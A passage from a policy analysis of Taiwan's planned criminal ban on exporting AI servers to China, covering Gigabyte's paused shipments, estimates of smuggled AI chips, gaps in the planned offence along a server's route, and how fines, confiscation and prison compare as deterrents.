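The economy ministry held 18 sessions in 2026 to remind businesses of Taiwanese and foreign export rules, and it was discussing the wider controls with companies in December, according to Stan. Neither 林 nor Stan reported any company publicly opposing the plan. Companies may have seen little to gain from defending sales that American law already forbids, particularly while Nvidia was re-examining shipments from Taiwan.

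### Gigabyte's paused orders

Gigabyte has paused some server orders for Southeast Asia while it waits for export permits, 商傳媒 reported on 7 December. The region accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of the company's server business. Gigabyte said overall demand had not fallen.

The American licence requirement of 19 November caused this pause, not Taiwan's proposal, which had not taken effect and concerned exports to China. Gigabyte told reporters that it would help customers apply to the US government and ship only after approval, according to Newtalk新聞. It expected reviews to take longer at first. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were also working out how the American rules would affect their supply chains and delivery dates.

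Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in *防堵中國繞道取得AI算力！輝達傳下令暫停向東南亞4國出貨伺服器* (倪, 2026). Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) attributes the halt to the tighter American rules. Asustek and Compal, another Taiwanese manufacturer, said their operations were normal. Kung said on 8 December that he had received no word of delayed shipments, at least from the American side.

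The pause gives some idea of how much a control hurts companies in a market where they still have lawful sales. Taiwan sold almost as much to Southeast Asia in October as to China and Hong Kong, and sales there were growing about twice as fast. An American licence requirement for that region can delay a lot of legitimate business, while a Taiwanese requirement for China mostly applies to sales that have already stopped.

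Share prices also suggest that investors worried more about a link to smuggling than about a new permit. Gigabyte's shares fell by as much as 3.2 per cent after Bloomberg reported the Taiwanese plan in June. On 30 November they fell by up to 6.76 per cent, after Bloomberg linked one of the company's servers to a data centre in Shanghai. The comparison is rough because these are single mornings in different markets.

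### How many chips reach China illegally

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on public evidence about a hidden trade.

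In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals that at least US$1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in three months. If an eight-chip server costs about US$500,000, that is 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At that rate, 64,000 chips would reach China in a year, well inside the range for 2024.

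The American case against Super Micro's co-founder also makes the bottom of the range look too low. At the same assumed price, the US$2.5 billion of servers in the alleged scheme would hold about 40,000 chips. Prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations, and the alleged scheme lasted more than one year, but it involved only one group.

Neither estimate includes a share for Taiwan. The largest shipment Taiwanese prosecutors have publicly described is the 74 servers in the Keelung case. With eight chips each, they held 592 chips, about 0.4 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for 2024. Taiwan's true share could be many times higher.

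It also depends on what "through Taiwan" means. Since TSMC makes most AI chips, most smuggled ones probably left the island first, many through a lawful sale to a first buyer. A Taiwanese export offence targets people who send a chip out of Taiwan knowing it will end up in China.

### From the factory to the final buyer

A smuggled server can start as an ordinary, legally built one. The first chance to stop the smuggling comes when someone places an order and names a false end user. If the seller has to apply for a permit, officials can ask who owns the buyer and whether its data centre has enough electricity to run the servers. A seller who lies to them also leaves evidence of what he knew.

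The next opportunity is at the port, where customs officers can open the crate and compare it with the permit. But if they stop a server before it leaves, the exporter may have committed no export crime, because Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act contains no clause on attempts and Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes an attempt only where a statute expressly provides for it. Prosecutors would again have to look for a forged document. The ministry cannot fix this by adding AI servers to a list, but legislators could with a short amendment, which would probably help officers at the port more than a doubled maximum sentence.

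If the server gets through and goes to Japan or Indonesia, prosecutors can still charge the Taiwanese exporter, but they must prove that he knew it was going on to China. The route alone proves little, because much lawful trade is indirect. China counted US$216.3 billion of imports from Taiwan in the first nine months of 2026, while Taiwan's own figures imply only about US$180 billion of exports to China and Hong Kong in ten months. Chinese customs generally record where goods were made, while Taiwanese customs record where the exporter said they were going. Most of the gap is probably ordinary goods passing through other countries, so officers cannot treat every stopover as suspicious.

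Taiwan has far less power over a server once an honest exporter has delivered it to a customer abroad. In November, for example, Bloomberg found that two Chinese companies had installed racks of Nvidia's advanced chips in a Shanghai data centre and used the equipment as security for loans. Reporters traced one 72-chip rack to Gigabyte using the rack's serial number and a public warranty database.

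Gigabyte said the serial number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer at the end of 2025. The company had obtained an American export licence beforehand and called itself a victim, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). It could not yet confirm that the rack was in Shanghai. It had asked the customer for proof of where the machine went, and said it would take action and stop supplies if the customer had broken the contract.

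If Gigabyte's account is right, the planned offence would not have prevented this diversion. The company shipped the rack to Malaysia with permission and did not know it would go further. The customer may have known, but it resold the rack outside Taiwan, beyond the reach of Taiwanese police. Taiwan could put the customer on its entity list, which would make the customer's next purchase harder.

The ministry could also make later checks a condition of the permit. For example, a manufacturer might have to confirm after six months that a server was still at the declared address, or report a repair request from an unexpected country. Journalists found the Gigabyte rack by using a serial number and a warranty database, and the manufacturer has better records than they do.

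Taiwanese companies also assemble servers in Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia, and some of these servers never pass through Taiwan. If a factory in Mexico sends one to a smuggler in Singapore, nothing has left Taiwan except perhaps the chips, which would have gone to a legitimate factory weeks earlier. Even a Taiwanese manager working in Mexico would normally be safe from prosecution at home, because the Criminal Code covers most crimes by citizens abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and Article 27 has no minimum. Chuang reported that the ministry plans to align with the American rule on foreign-made goods. That might eventually extend Taiwan's authority to such servers, but adding them to an export list would not.

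The planned offence also would not apply when a company in Beijing rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, because the servers stay where the exporter said they would. Only the new American rule covers such rentals, and it applies only to the largest ones.

A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary could also design a chip and have a manufacturer such as TSMC make it. In June, two US senators asked the Trump administration to stop manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for such subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). If the subsidiary keeps the finished chips outside China, an offence based on destination would not cover them either.

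### The fine, the hardware and prison

The fine for exporting a controlled server to China without a permit is at most NT$3 million, unless officials raise it to match the offender's gains. The table compares this maximum with the value of three shipments, assuming that an eight-chip server costs US$500,000 (NT$16 million), or NT$2 million per chip.

| Shipment | Value | NT$3 million as a share of the value |
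|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip server | NT$16 million | 3 ÷ 16 = 19% |
| One 72-chip rack | 72 × 2 = NT$144 million | 3 ÷ 144 = 2.1% |
| The 74 Keelung servers | 74 × 16 = NT$1,184 million | 3 ÷ 1,184 = 0.25% |

That maximum of NT$3 million is trivial for a large manufacturer. Foxconn's revenue in November was NT$1.26 trillion, or about NT$3 million every six seconds, according to DIGITIMES's *AI仍強勁！ 鴻海累計1~11月營收破新台幣10兆大關* (2026). A one-month trading suspension would worry the company far more.

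Losing the hardware would hurt a smuggler much more than paying the fine. The alleged profit in the Keelung case was about NT$9 million per server. If a smuggler makes that on each server that gets through and loses NT$16 million on each one that officials confiscate, he breaks even when they catch 36 per cent of the servers (9 ÷ (9 + 16) = 0.36). Adding a fine of NT$3 million for each server caught lowers the break-even rate only to 32 per cent.

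Officials sometimes return goods they have stopped. Customs gave back the computers that GIGAIPC, the Gigabyte subsidiary, had shipped towards Iran, and the company tried again. A criminal conviction would generally let a court confiscate hardware that the offender still owned and had used or prepared for the crime. This may be one of the more useful effects of the new offence, though the lack of a clause on attempts would limit it.

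Prison adds a penalty that a company cannot bear on an employee's behalf. Making the exports a crime also lets prosecutors search offices and ask a court to detain suspects even when nobody has forged anything, which they cannot do over an administrative violation. But a maximum sentence of five years will deter few people who expect to get away with it. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a review of research on crime, Nagin (2013) concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

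The threat of prison should most deter people with ordinary careers. Smugglers need a sales manager to approve the customer or a freight agent to accept the paperwork, and those people may receive only a small part of the profit. A manager who ignores a doubtful address in Japan now risks dismissal, and under the ban would also risk prison. The organiser in China who pays for the servers would face no new risk unless he travelled to Taiwan.
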